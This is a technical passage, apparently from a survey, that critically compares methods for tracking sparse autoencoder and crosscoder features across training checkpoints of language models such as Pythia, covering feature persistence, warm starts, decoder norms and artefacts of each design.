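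The SAEs had very little training data compared with the 8 billion activation vectors used by Bricken and colleagues. The stated training setup of 4,000 steps with 64 tokens each gives a total of 256,000 tokens, but an appendix lists the standard budget as 128,000. The study also gives conflicting dictionary sizes. The methods section lists 64 latents per dimension, or 49,152 in each SAE for Pythia 160M, while one table caption lists four per dimension. The larger figure is probably right, because the tables include latents numbered above 48,000. In that case, the average latent was active on only about 170 tokens during the SAE's training.

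This study counts a latent as active only if it fires on at least 0.5 per cent of tokens, about eight times the average for a dictionary of this size. At the end of training, 2,408 of the nearly 200,000 latents across the four layers studied in Pythia 160M met this condition. A latent for a rare subject would almost never qualify, so these births and deaths are weak evidence about the specific features that SAEs are supposed to reveal.

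### Fifty latents that persist

Stecher and colleagues call a latent persistent if it can be matched from one checkpoint to the next across at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent latents in Pythia 160M and 49 in Pythia 410M. None of the 51 were in the last layer of Pythia 160M, where most latents disappeared late in training. In that model, 37 of the 51 were present at step 1,000, when the loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

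This early start is partly built into the definition, because an unbroken chain that covers four of the six checkpoints has to begin by step 40,000. Requiring five checkpoints raises the share of latents present at step 1,000 from 73 per cent to 86 per cent, and requiring six raises it to 100 per cent. The same 37 latents are present at step 1,000 in each case, and only the total changes. Stecher and colleagues argue that the rising share strengthens the result, but a latent that appears at all six checkpoints must be present at the first.

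It is also unclear how many latents would persist by luck. Paulo and Belrose found a 42 per cent overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds on Pythia 160M, which gives a rough estimate, though they used larger training sets and a stricter matching rule. If every latent had a 42 per cent chance of reappearing at each new checkpoint, 1.3 per cent would survive five comparisons. In the life-history study, 37 of the 3,198 latents active at step 1,000 (1.2 per cent) survived all five.

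That calculation is only a rough guide, because some latents are much easier to find again than others. Stecher and colleagues also report that 43 per cent of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 survived to the end. That would be over 300 latents, far more than the 37 counted as persistent, unless persistent latents had to meet further conditions, as one caption implies. Repeating the analysis with other initialisations changed the number of persistent latents by at most 12 per cent, but the latents themselves may have differed. Matching two independent SAEs from one checkpoint, with the same rule and threshold, would give the missing baseline.

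To test whether persistent latents matter to the model, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once across the four layers and measured the increase in loss. They then did the same with two comparison groups of similar size. The first group ranked as high as the persistent latents in a hierarchy, where a latent ranks higher if the tokens it fires on include those of many other latents. The second group was at the bottom of the hierarchy but fired about as often as the persistent latents. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95 per cent intervals.

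| Latents removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| High in the hierarchy, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia 410M, the persistent latents clearly matter more than either comparison group. In Pythia 160M, the evidence is weaker because their interval overlaps with that of the other high-ranking latents. Stecher and colleagues also report that the persistent latents have 91 times the effect of those at the bottom, but this ratio is meaningless when the smaller effect is indistinguishable from zero. The intervals reflect variation between 32 pieces of test text, but not between SAEs. An appendix gives 1.00 instead of 0.90 for the full set of 51. The paper also describes the ablation inconsistently, as setting the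 latents to zero in one place and replacing them with their averages in another.

In a further test, Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 latents by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 with poor labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17). Many of the 19 fire on broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and the boundaries of HTML code. So the latents whose removal raised the loss most are not the readable features one would hope to follow through training.

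Stecher and colleagues also tried to use latents' activity at step 1,000 to predict which ones would persist. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.80, but only 4 of the 37 latents it ranked highest persisted. This was still nine times the rate expected by chance.

At step 1,000, the persistent latents already fired in patterns similar to their final ones, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to their final directions. The similarity in firing depends on how the study selected these latents, because every link in a chain required similar firing, but the matching did not require the directions to change. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions into the final SAEs, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia 160M and 0.61 nats in Pythia 410M, which was at least as harmful as removing the latents altogether.

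### Comparing dictionaries without matching

To track how common different kinds of features are, researchers can classify the latents at each checkpoint and compare the share of each kind, without matching individual latents across checkpoints. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues did this in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) for five models trained on English and Japanese, with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They trained an independent SAE for each layer and checkpoint, each on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They classified a latent as English or Japanese if more than 90 per cent of its strong activations came from that language, and as mixed otherwise.

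They also scored how far the tokens that activate a latent share a meaning. The score compares two entropies:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}}.$$

Semantic entropy here is token entropy recalculated after grouping tokens with similar meanings. In the paper's example, a latent fires on "dog" half the time, on "cat" 40 per cent of the time and on "hat" 10 per cent. Grouping the two animals reduces the entropy by about two thirds, so R is 0.66. The groups always come from the token vectors of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, so they are the same for latents from every checkpoint.

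In the middle layers of the largest model, the latents went through three stages. Up to about 400 million training tokens, most were mixed and had low scores, and the examples look like random words from both languages. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, they became more specific to one language and their scores rose. One latent from this period fires on "give", "gave" and "given". After that, the share of mixed latents grew again while scores stayed high, and latents appeared that fire on a word and its translation, such as "ritual" and its Japanese equivalent.

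This agrees with the growing overlap between languages among BLOOM's neurons. Inaba and colleagues also inserted parts of the final model's activations into a half-trained model. The bilingual parts improved its performance, which suggests that the bilingual latents describe something the model can use.

An earlier version of the paper, *How LLMs Learn* (2025), looked at six checkpoints of the 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240. The researchers sorted 100 latents by hand at each checkpoint. Latents that fire on one token became more common until the middle of training, and latents for broader concepts became more common after that. The share with no clear meaning fell throughout.

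These are the most direct measurements of polysemanticity over training in this group of studies, but they measure latents in the residual stream, and those latents could become more monosemantic while neurons stay the same. Some features also score lower because they are broad. A latent for building materials, which fires on phrases such as "brick and sandstone", scored 0.55 because its tokens vary even though they share a meaning. The "ritual" latent scored 0.62 and the "give" latent scored 1, although both seem to have a single meaning. A latent that fires on only one token scores 1 by definition.

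The low starting point is also open to question. Heap and colleagues found that many latents in untrained Pythia models were simple word detectors, whereas latents from very early checkpoints of the bilingual models fired on seemingly unrelated tokens. The studies used different models, and the bilingual models had already had a little training, but it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. If latents start as word detectors, the later change is a shift from words to concepts rather than a rise from random latents to specific ones.

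Without matching, the shares cannot show what happened to any individual latent. A rise in bilingual latents would produce the same curves whether English latents had started to fire on Japanese as well or new latents had replaced them.

### Reading old checkpoints with the final SAE

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, studied a much larger model, Pythia 12B, at 25 checkpoints. They trained one SAE at the last checkpoint and applied it to all the others, so each latent has the same weights throughout and doesn't need to be matched across checkpoints.

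The SAE was unusually small, with 512 latents for a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, and only one latent could be active at a time. Its inputs were activation vectors from about 26,000 multiple-choice questions, one per question, rather than from ordinary text. In effect, it sorted the questions into at most 512 groups. A language model named the groups, and the researchers kept the names that predicted membership well.

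Sawmya and colleagues report that fewer than 3 per cent of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps and more than 99 per cent were active at the end. The share rose by 17.5 percentage points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 steps, and then rose by 55.9 points. They suggest that the dip reflects either a reorganisation of the model's features or a temporary problem with training.

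The dip could also occur without the model losing any features, if their directions drifted away from their final positions and then returned. The encoder detects each feature in its final direction, so a feature that the model already represents in a different direction will seem absent. The value of 99 per cent at the final checkpoint is expected, because the SAE was trained on that checkpoint.

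Another problem is that exactly one latent is active on each question, so the share of active concepts depends on how many different latents are active across the questions. If all the activations at an early checkpoint have a large component in common, the same few latents could be active on nearly every question, even if smaller differences between the activations still distinguish the subjects.

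Sawmya and colleagues also found that latents for physics, mathematics and law became active early, while those for history, biology and chemistry stayed inactive until about step 10,000. The latents' labels are a reason to treat this comparison with caution. The three latents assigned to history are labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". A chemistry latent labelled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" got a perfect F1 score on the labelling test. That test used ten questions, and a label that lists two unrelated topics can pass it easily, so a high score is no evidence that a latent is monosemantic.

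### Warm starts

Xu and colleagues introduced warm starts for this purpose in a method they call SAE-Track. The idea is that if a model's activations change only slightly between checkpoints, the old SAE should need only a little more training. They support this with a short theorem. Let η be the learning rate, G an upper limit on the length of the gradient, and L the most that the activations can change for each unit of change in the weights θ. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by at most ηG, so the activations x satisfy

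$$\|x_t - x_{t-1}\| \le L\,\|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\| \le \eta L G.$$

With a small enough learning rate, the activations change as little as one likes in a single step.

Checkpoints, however, are often 1,000 steps apart. The changes at each step could all point the same way, so the limit on change between two checkpoints is 1,000 times the limit for one step and may rule out very little. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not meet their assumptions, and they use the theorem to motivate the method. Even if the activations changed smoothly, the latents might not, because a small change in the data could make a quite different dictionary the best one.

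In their main example, a layer of Pythia 410M, they trained the first SAE on the untrained model's activations for 300 million tokens. Each later SAE started with the previous one's weights and trained on 5 million tokens at each of the next four checkpoints and 15 million at each one after that. They used every available checkpoint up to about step 22,000 and roughly every fifth one afterwards. The last SAE had a similar loss, explained variance and L0 to one trained from scratch on the final model. Those figures describe overall quality, so the two SAEs could still contain different latents.

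### From words to concepts

Xu and colleagues followed latents by index and read the examples that activated each one most. They divided the latents into token-level latents, which fire on a particular word such as "century", and concept-level latents, which fire on related words such as "authentication" and "getRole()". Many token-level latents already existed in the untrained model, alongside others that looked like noise. In a second phase, the noisy latents began to fire on related words, and concept-level latents appeared. Both kinds stabilized in the last phase.

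Some latents fired on the same word throughout training, some switched to another word or a broader concept, and some began as noise and became coherent. A latent for the word "firm" fired at first on both company names and firm mattresses, and by the end only on companies. The model may have learned to separate the two senses, or the SAE may have moved one of them to another latent. Following a single latent index across checkpoints does not show which happened.

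To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 examples that activated a latent most at the final checkpoint. They then went back through training and compared the model's activations on those examples:

$$M_i(t) = \text{sim}(A_i^t) - \text{sim}(A_{\text{random}}^t),$$

where sim is the average cosine similarity between pairs, $A_i^t$ holds the activations for latent i's examples at step t, and $A_{\text{random}}^t$ holds those for random examples. For token-level latents, the score was high from the start, as one would expect when the examples share a word. For concept-level latents, it started low and rose gradually.

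This is their best evidence that words come before concepts, because it depends much less on the warm starts. Only the final SAE chooses the examples, and the similarities come straight from the model, so inherited weights in the intermediate SAEs cannot produce the rise. However, the measure only tracks when examples that the final SAE groups together become similar, so it misses any feature that formed early and later disappeared. Choosing examples this way is also likely to produce some increase towards the end by itself.

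The same work warns that similarity scores can be misleading early in training. In one of Stanford's small GPT-2 models, all activations briefly pointed in nearly the same direction, and even random pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1. If random examples have a similarity of 0.98, the score cannot exceed 0.02, however well a feature has formed. Latents also changed abruptly near this point, and tracking was unreliable until the collapse had passed. Only one of the tested models had such a severe collapse. Subtracting the average activation first might remove much of the problem, since it would remove what all tokens share.

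### Directions that keep moving

Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction during training with its final direction. Similarity was low early on, rose rapidly in the middle phase and plateaued near the end. Many directions kept changing after the meaning of the latent's top examples had stabilized.

Stecher and colleagues trained independent SAEs and also found that firing patterns settled before directions. Both results have an obvious weakness. Stecher and colleagues matched latents by activation, which selects those with stable firing, while Xu and colleagues used warm starts, which push each latent towards its previous direction. But a warm start should make directions look more stable than they are, so inherited weights are unlikely to explain the movement that Xu and colleagues observed. Since the two studies agree, some features probably keep their meaning while the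 model changes how it represents them.

If feature directions also move in MLP activations, neurons could change their meanings while the layer keeps the same features, as when the dog and Python features swapped directions in the two-neuron example. Both studies used the residual stream, so they don't show whether this happens in MLP layers.

### Do inherited weights exaggerate stability?

A warm-started SAE begins with the weights learned at the previous checkpoint, and a short training run may leave it close to them even if a fresh SAE would find a better dictionary. A latent can then keep an old meaning because the training loss does not push it to change. When the model learns something new, the SAE has to use an inactive latent or repurpose one that already has a meaning, so its dictionary depends on earlier checkpoints as well as the current one.

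Xu and colleagues tested part of this by running the process backwards, from the final SAE to the first checkpoint. They were concerned that early features might leave no room in the dictionary for later ones. The backward series showed the same overall pattern, with concept-level scores rising over training and directions approaching their final positions. This is good evidence that the trend does not depend on the order in which the SAEs are trained.

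The backward series doesn't settle whether latents look too stable, because each of its SAEs also inherits weights from a neighbour, which could hold latents in place in either direction. Training two more series from different random starts would be a better test. If the latent for "firm" narrows to companies in all of them, the change is probably in the model. If it narrows in only one, the SAE is the more likely cause.

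A researcher could also keep training an SAE on a single checkpoint for another 15 million tokens. Because the model is fixed, any change in the latents comes from the SAE. This measures how much the latents drift on their own, but it would not reveal latents that should have changed and did not. Finding those requires training a fresh SAE at a later checkpoint and checking whether it contains features that the warm-started one lacks.

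Some latents in SAE-Track switched meanings, others became coherent, and most changed direction substantially. Xu and colleagues reject strict tracking of the earliest latents. They note that features can merge, that checkpoints may be too far apart, and that SAE training partly determines which of many possible features appear. They describe the method as a tool for studying feature dynamics rather than for enforcing consistent identities.

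### Births, deaths and changes of meaning

Independently trained SAEs tend to exaggerate feature turnover, because any difference between their dictionaries looks like a change in the model. Warm starts reduce these differences but can hide real changes.

| Change in the model | Independent SAEs with matching | Warm starts |
|---|---|---|
| A feature appears | A birth, among false births from SAE differences | A silent latent starts to fire, or an old one changes meaning |
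| A feature disappears | A death, among false deaths | A latent falls silent or takes on another meaning |
| A feature gradually changes | The same latent above the threshold, a death and a birth below it | The same index throughout |

A claim that a feature appeared or disappeared is therefore stronger if it comes from a warm-started series, provided that the researcher checks for latents that have kept their index but now represent a different feature. For persistence, however, a latent that recurs across independently trained SAEs is a better candidate for a stable feature than one that only kept its index.

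Changes of meaning are the hardest to establish with either design. In a matched chain, every link can pass the threshold even if the last latent has little in common with the first. If two successive links each have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the first and last latents can be as low as 0.28. With warm starts, a latent keeps the same index however much its meaning changes. Comparing the first and last firing patterns on the same text addresses both problems.

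Few studies have combined the designs, though they work well together. A warm-started series could cover all the checkpoints, with two or three independent SAEs trained at each of a handful of them. Comparing the two would show how many of the series' latents also appear from another random start, and whether any new latents are missing from the series. Counting features per neuron would also require training the SAEs on MLP activations.

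## Learning one dictionary for many checkpoints

With separate or warm-started SAEs, a researcher still has to check whether a latent at one checkpoint represents the same feature as a latent at another. A crosscoder removes the need for this check by training a single dictionary on all the checkpoints together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to track features spread over several layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applies them instead to one layer at many checkpoints.

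### Shared activations, separate decoders

The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint. Let $a^\theta(x)$ be the layer's activation vector on token x at checkpoint θ. Each latent has one activation per token, which the encoder computes from all the checkpoints at once. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's vector:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\theta w_i^\theta \cdot a^\theta(x) + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = b^\theta + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^\theta.$$

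Here $w_i^\theta$ is latent i's encoder weights at checkpoint θ, $d_i^\theta$ is its decoder vector there, and the b terms are biases. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\sum_\theta \|a^\theta(x) - \hat a^\theta(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i^\theta\|.$$

The decoder directions in the SAEs described earlier all had length 1, but a crosscoder's decoder vectors can vary in length, and a feature's lengths across checkpoints show how it changes during the model's training. If the model lacks a feature at some checkpoint, adding that feature to the reconstruction only increases the error, so training the crosscoder shrinks the feature's decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero. The penalty includes the decoder vectors' lengths because training could otherwise lower it by making all the activations tiny and all the decoder vectors long.

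### Reading decoder norms

As an invented example, suppose a latent for French has an activation of 2 on a French token, no other latent is active, and λ is 0.2. At a given checkpoint, French adds a vector of length a to the model's activations, and the latent's decoder vector points in the same direction and has length n. The loss at that checkpoint is (a − 2n)² + 0.2 × 2n, which is lowest when 2n = a − 0.1, or when n = 0 if a is below 0.1.

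| Step | Strength of French in the model (a) | Decoder norm (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 143,000 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

A researcher would conclude from the norms that the feature forms mostly between steps 512 and 2,000, peaks around step 20,000 and then weakens. Only the shape of this curve is meaningful, because doubling the latent's activations and halving all five norms would change neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. For this reason, the heights of two latents' curves are not comparable, and Ge and colleagues divide each latent's norms by their maximum when they plot them.

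Ge and colleagues rescale the activations at each checkpoint to the same average length, so the norms also depend on everything else in the layer. The fall from 1.0 to 0.6 could mean that the French feature became weaker or that other features became stronger. They saw this effect in one of Stanford's GPT-2 models, where large vectors encoding each token's position dominated the activations early in training and made the other features look weaker than they were.

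To test whether the decoder norm measures a feature's presence, they trained a linear classifier at each checkpoint to predict from the model's activations whether a latent was active. The classifier's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867, so a feature with a high norm is usually easy to read from the activations. This supports the method well, but the test used a dictionary of only 6,144 latents, and the main results come from much larger ones.

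### Features that form around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the output of a middle layer in Pythia 160M and in Pythia 6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Their main dictionaries had 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one, and they trained each on 800 million tokens. At each checkpoint of the smaller model, the crosscoder had about the same L0 and explained variance as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

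Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already strong in the untrained model, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. These are probably the simple word detectors that Heap and colleagues found in untrained models. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the actual onset could be somewhat earlier or later.

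The same pattern appeared in two more Pythia 160M runs with different random seeds, in GPT-2, with a different collection of text, and with only 16 checkpoints, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The first two layers of Pythia 160M were an exception because most of their latents existed from the start.

Most latents that formed during training lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, because a latent that forms at step 1,000 can be present at only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 per cent. The model seems to keep most of what it learns, at least among the features the crosscoder finds.

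The decoder directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, and they rotated more slowly afterwards. Xu and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues also found that directions move, but a crosscoder needs neither warm starts nor matching to track them. The sharp turn at step 1,000 is weaker evidence of rotation, because these latents had very short decoder vectors before then, and the direction of a vector close to zero may be mostly noise.

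More complex features had a weak tendency to peak later. A language model rated 100 latents for complexity, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer among latents of known types in Pythia 6.9B. Latents that respond to the previous token formed at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction latents, which fire when a sequence of tokens begins to repeat, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

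### Two phases of learning

The model's loss falls steeply before step 1,000, when few new latents have formed. To find out what it learns in that period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur in text. The predictions quickly matched both sets of frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value that such frequencies allow. Ge and colleagues call this period a statistical learning phase and the next a feature learning phase.

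The contrast may be less sharp than the names suggest. Predicting the next token from pair frequencies requires only the identity of the current token, and the untrained model already has features for individual words. The model could learn these frequencies by changing how later layers use the existing features, without forming new latents in a middle layer.

Ge and colleagues also looked for a change in superposition. They adapted a measure from Elhage and colleagues that gives each latent a share of the layer's dimensions:

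$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2},$$

where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1 and all vectors come from the same checkpoint. In the two-neuron example, French overlaps with nothing and gets a whole dimension, while dog and Python point in opposite directions and get half a dimension each. The total is 2, the number of dimensions available.

In both models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia 160M it eventually reached about 70 per cent of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model compresses its initial features to make room for new ones. That fits the crowding account of polysemanticity, but the total does not measure how many features share the space. Two features at right angles in two dimensions also give a total of 2, without any superposition.

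### Connecting latents to behaviour

A latent with a large norm may still have no effect on a given task. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each latent contributed to a score m, such as the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. For a sentence x and a version x̃ in which the verb should take the other form, the estimate is

$$\text{attr}_i = \big(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

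The difference in brackets is how much the latent's activation changes between the two sentences, and the derivative is how sensitive the score is to that activation. The derivative can vary between the two activations, so they averaged it over ten points in that range.

In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns became important first. Latents that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, became important later. Three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the way the model handled the phrase seems to have changed several times. Yao and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying information about the subject changed in a similar way.

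Removing a few tens of top latents disrupted performance on agreement, repeated sequences, and a task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Keeping only the top latents restored performance on the first two tasks but not the third, which probably depends on more than these latents. The ranking used each latent's average contribution over all 32 checkpoints, so it could easily miss a latent that mattered only briefly during training.

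### Three checkpoints at a time

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints. They picked points where there was a shift in either the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement or the similarity of its middle-layer activations between checkpoints. For Pythia 1B, their main triplet was at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. The first two are at roughly steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the onset that Ge and colleagues found. They also studied OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary.

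Their measure, the relative indirect effect (RelIE), replaces decoder norms with effects on a task. The indirect effect of latent i at checkpoint c, $\text{IE}_i^c$, is how far setting the latent to zero shifts the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one. They estimate it with gradients, and then calculate each checkpoint's share:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

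In Pythia, a latent for the word "woman" mattered for agreement early in training (with a score of 0.55), hardly at all at 4 billion tokens (0.10), and again at the end (0.34).

The formula uses absolute values, so a latent that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would get the same share for both. Bayazit and colleagues set effects below 0.1 to zero. If they did this before calculating the shares, a latent with effects of 0.11 and 0.09 at two checkpoints would look exclusive to the first.

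To validate RelIE, they removed important latents one at a time in crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints and measured the ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints. In Pythia, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with the corresponding share of decoder norms. The correlation with RelIE mainly shows that the gradient estimate is accurate, because RelIE estimates the same kind of damage. Decoder norms track the damage ratio fairly well, even though they measure a feature's presence and not its use.

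Bayazit and colleagues labelled the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint by reading their top examples, without seeing the RelIE scores. In Pythia, the early latents fired on particular words and word endings, such as "man" and "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, some latents fired on whole groups of words, such as plural nouns for people, and by the final checkpoint, latents for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs had also appeared. Accuracy barely changed after 4 billion tokens, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed these later changes.

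In BLOOM, they report that language-specific latents were replaced by ones that work across languages. The best evidence is the overlap between the ten most important latents for each language. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents, and most of those Hindi shared detected punctuation or brackets. The latents' labels are weaker evidence. Of the six important latents specific to the last checkpoint in the English and French test, five had no clear meaning and one detected punctuation. A latent for relative pronouns in several languages was already present at the first checkpoint.

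### Comparing shared and separate dictionaries

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) usefully compares the designs, but its dictionaries describe the unembedding matrix, not hidden activations. This matrix, the last in the model, has one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of that row with the final hidden vector is the token's score. The rows are weights, so fitting a dictionary to them requires no text, and a row belongs to the same token at every checkpoint.

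For Pythia 160M, He and colleagues compared a dictionary shared by 32 checkpoints with 32 separate SAEs and with a single SAE trained on the final checkpoint. Each had 8,192 latents.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by 32 checkpoints | 0.776 | about 204 |
| Separate SAE for each checkpoint | 0.729 to 0.824 | 925 to 1,150 |
| Final-checkpoint SAE, on that checkpoint | 0.793 | 1,088 |

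The separate SAEs needed about five times as many active latents as the shared dictionary for a similar fit. Part of the gap may come from training, because the shared dictionary was trained for 300 passes over the data and the SAEs for only 100. The gap may also be specific to the unembedding matrix, since Ge and colleagues found similar numbers of active latents (L0) for crosscoders and separate SAEs on hidden activations.

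The SAE trained on the final checkpoint fitted that checkpoint well but failed on the early ones. Sawmya and colleagues also applied a final-checkpoint SAE to earlier checkpoints, using the hidden activations of Pythia 12B. The failure is therefore a further reason to doubt that an inactive latent in their results means the model lacks the corresponding concept.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) also apply one fixed SAE to other checkpoints, but they train an independent SAE at each checkpoint as well. They compare a latent's original activations with its activations under the fixed SAE and with those of the best-matching latent in the independent SAE, then keep the higher correlation. This lowers the risk of missing a feature that has moved, but it also makes features look more persistent, because the best match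 among many latents can have a fairly high correlation by chance.

The unembedding matrix also affects how to interpret RelIE. He and colleagues found that this matrix reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600 in Pythia. At step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden vectors of Pythia 6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's verb predictions were still at chance. Early in training, a latent may therefore have little effect on the verb because the model cannot yet translate the feature into its output, even though a probe at the same checkpoint would detect the feature.

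### False exclusivity and false sharing

In the invented example, the French feature had a strength of 0.1 at step 0, but the sparsity penalty reduced its decoder norm there to zero, so the latent looks exclusive to the later checkpoints. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder et al., 2025) studies such distortions in crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training.

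Ge and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off as a latent's contribution grows. This shrinks strong features much less, but the penalty is as steep as before near zero, so it can still erase weak ones. They also count a latent as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its decoder norm there exceeds a threshold. This keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints, but it also leaves small positive norms where a feature is absent. A small norm therefore doesn't establish whether the feature is present, and the classifier test described above is a good way to check.

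A second kind of false exclusivity arises when several latents represent the same feature at different points in training. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all fired on long repeated passages, each present in a different period of training. In a plot of their norms, it would look as if two features had disappeared and two new ones had formed. The penalty does little to prevent this because it is summed over checkpoints, so one latent present throughout incurs the same penalty as three that cover the same period in succession. The main limit on splitting is the number of latents available, and the larger dictionaries did split this feature into more pieces.

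Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often. They found the pieces by searching for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 across all checkpoints. After step 2,000, almost exactly one piece was active at each checkpoint. Anyone counting births and deaths could run the same search and merge the pieces before counting.

The opposite error, false sharing, would put two unrelated features from different periods into one latent. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages this because the latent would fire on both features' tokens at every checkpoint and add noise to the reconstruction. The settings matter, though. After sorting latents by whether their norms started high and decayed, stayed high, or rose late, He and colleagues repeated the sorting for Pythia 160M with different sparsity weights.

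| Sparsity weight λ | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The model is the same in every row, so the share of persistent latents depends heavily on the dictionary. The fits with λ of 1.0 and 1.8 also included an extra loss term to discourage dead latents. One possible explanation is that, with fewer latents allowed per row, each has to cover more periods of training, which would be false sharing.

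The choice of checkpoints has a similar effect. In Pythia 1B, 24 per cent of latents decayed early, but only 0.02 per cent did when He and colleagues fitted a dictionary that started at step 256. The period of reorganisation was much more stable and was the same in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. Repeating the fit with other widths, sparsity weights and sets of checkpoints is the best protection against these artefacts. Conclusions about when change happens seem to vary less across these fits than conclusions about how many features persist.

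### Brief features and changes of meaning

A crosscoder misses features that come and go between checkpoints, and it may also miss a feature present at only one checkpoint, because its loss adds up errors over all checkpoints. Representing a feature of strength 1 removes up to one unit of squared error per checkpoint each time the feature occurs. Representing a feature present at 20 checkpoints can therefore reduce the error up to 20 times as much as representing an equally common one present at a single checkpoint, yet each takes up one latent. Separate SAEs do not have this bias, so training a few at checkpoints of interest would show whether the crosscoder has missed short-lived features.

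The fit can also be uneven across checkpoints. When Bayazit and colleagues put the reconstructions from their Pythia triplet back into the model, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end. They attribute the small early increase to the model's already high loss. Even so, the dictionary leaves out more of what the final model uses, so a count of latents could underestimate how many features the model gained late in training.

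Shared activations also make it hard to see a change of meaning. The "firm" latent of Xu and colleagues became narrower when it stopped firing on mattresses. A latent in the basic crosscoder can't do this, because it fires on the same tokens at every checkpoint. The crosscoder would instead need two latents, a persistent one for companies and a fading one for mattresses. The researcher would then see a feature disappear, although the model may only have separated two senses of a word. Because their activations are shared, the crosscoder's latents also can't become more or less polysemantic over time.

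### What happens to the neurons

Decoder norms contain no information about how polysemantic neurons are. If dog and Python swap directions in the two-neuron example, the decoder vector for dog changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Its norm is 1 before and after the swap, so the curve stays flat even though both neurons change meaning.

The decoder vectors would show the swap only if the crosscoder is trained on MLP activations. Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues used the outputs of whole layers, whose coordinates are not neurons. With a crosscoder trained on MLP activations, a researcher could leave out latents whose decoder norm is close to zero, divide each remaining decoder vector by its norm, and then count latents per neuron as with an SAE.

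This would solve one problem with counting latents from separate SAEs. Because the latents are the same at every checkpoint, the researcher could group related ones once and use that grouping throughout. A feature divided between several latents over time would not inflate the count if those latents were in one group. None of the crosscoder studies described here has tried this.

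## What each method costs across checkpoints and layers

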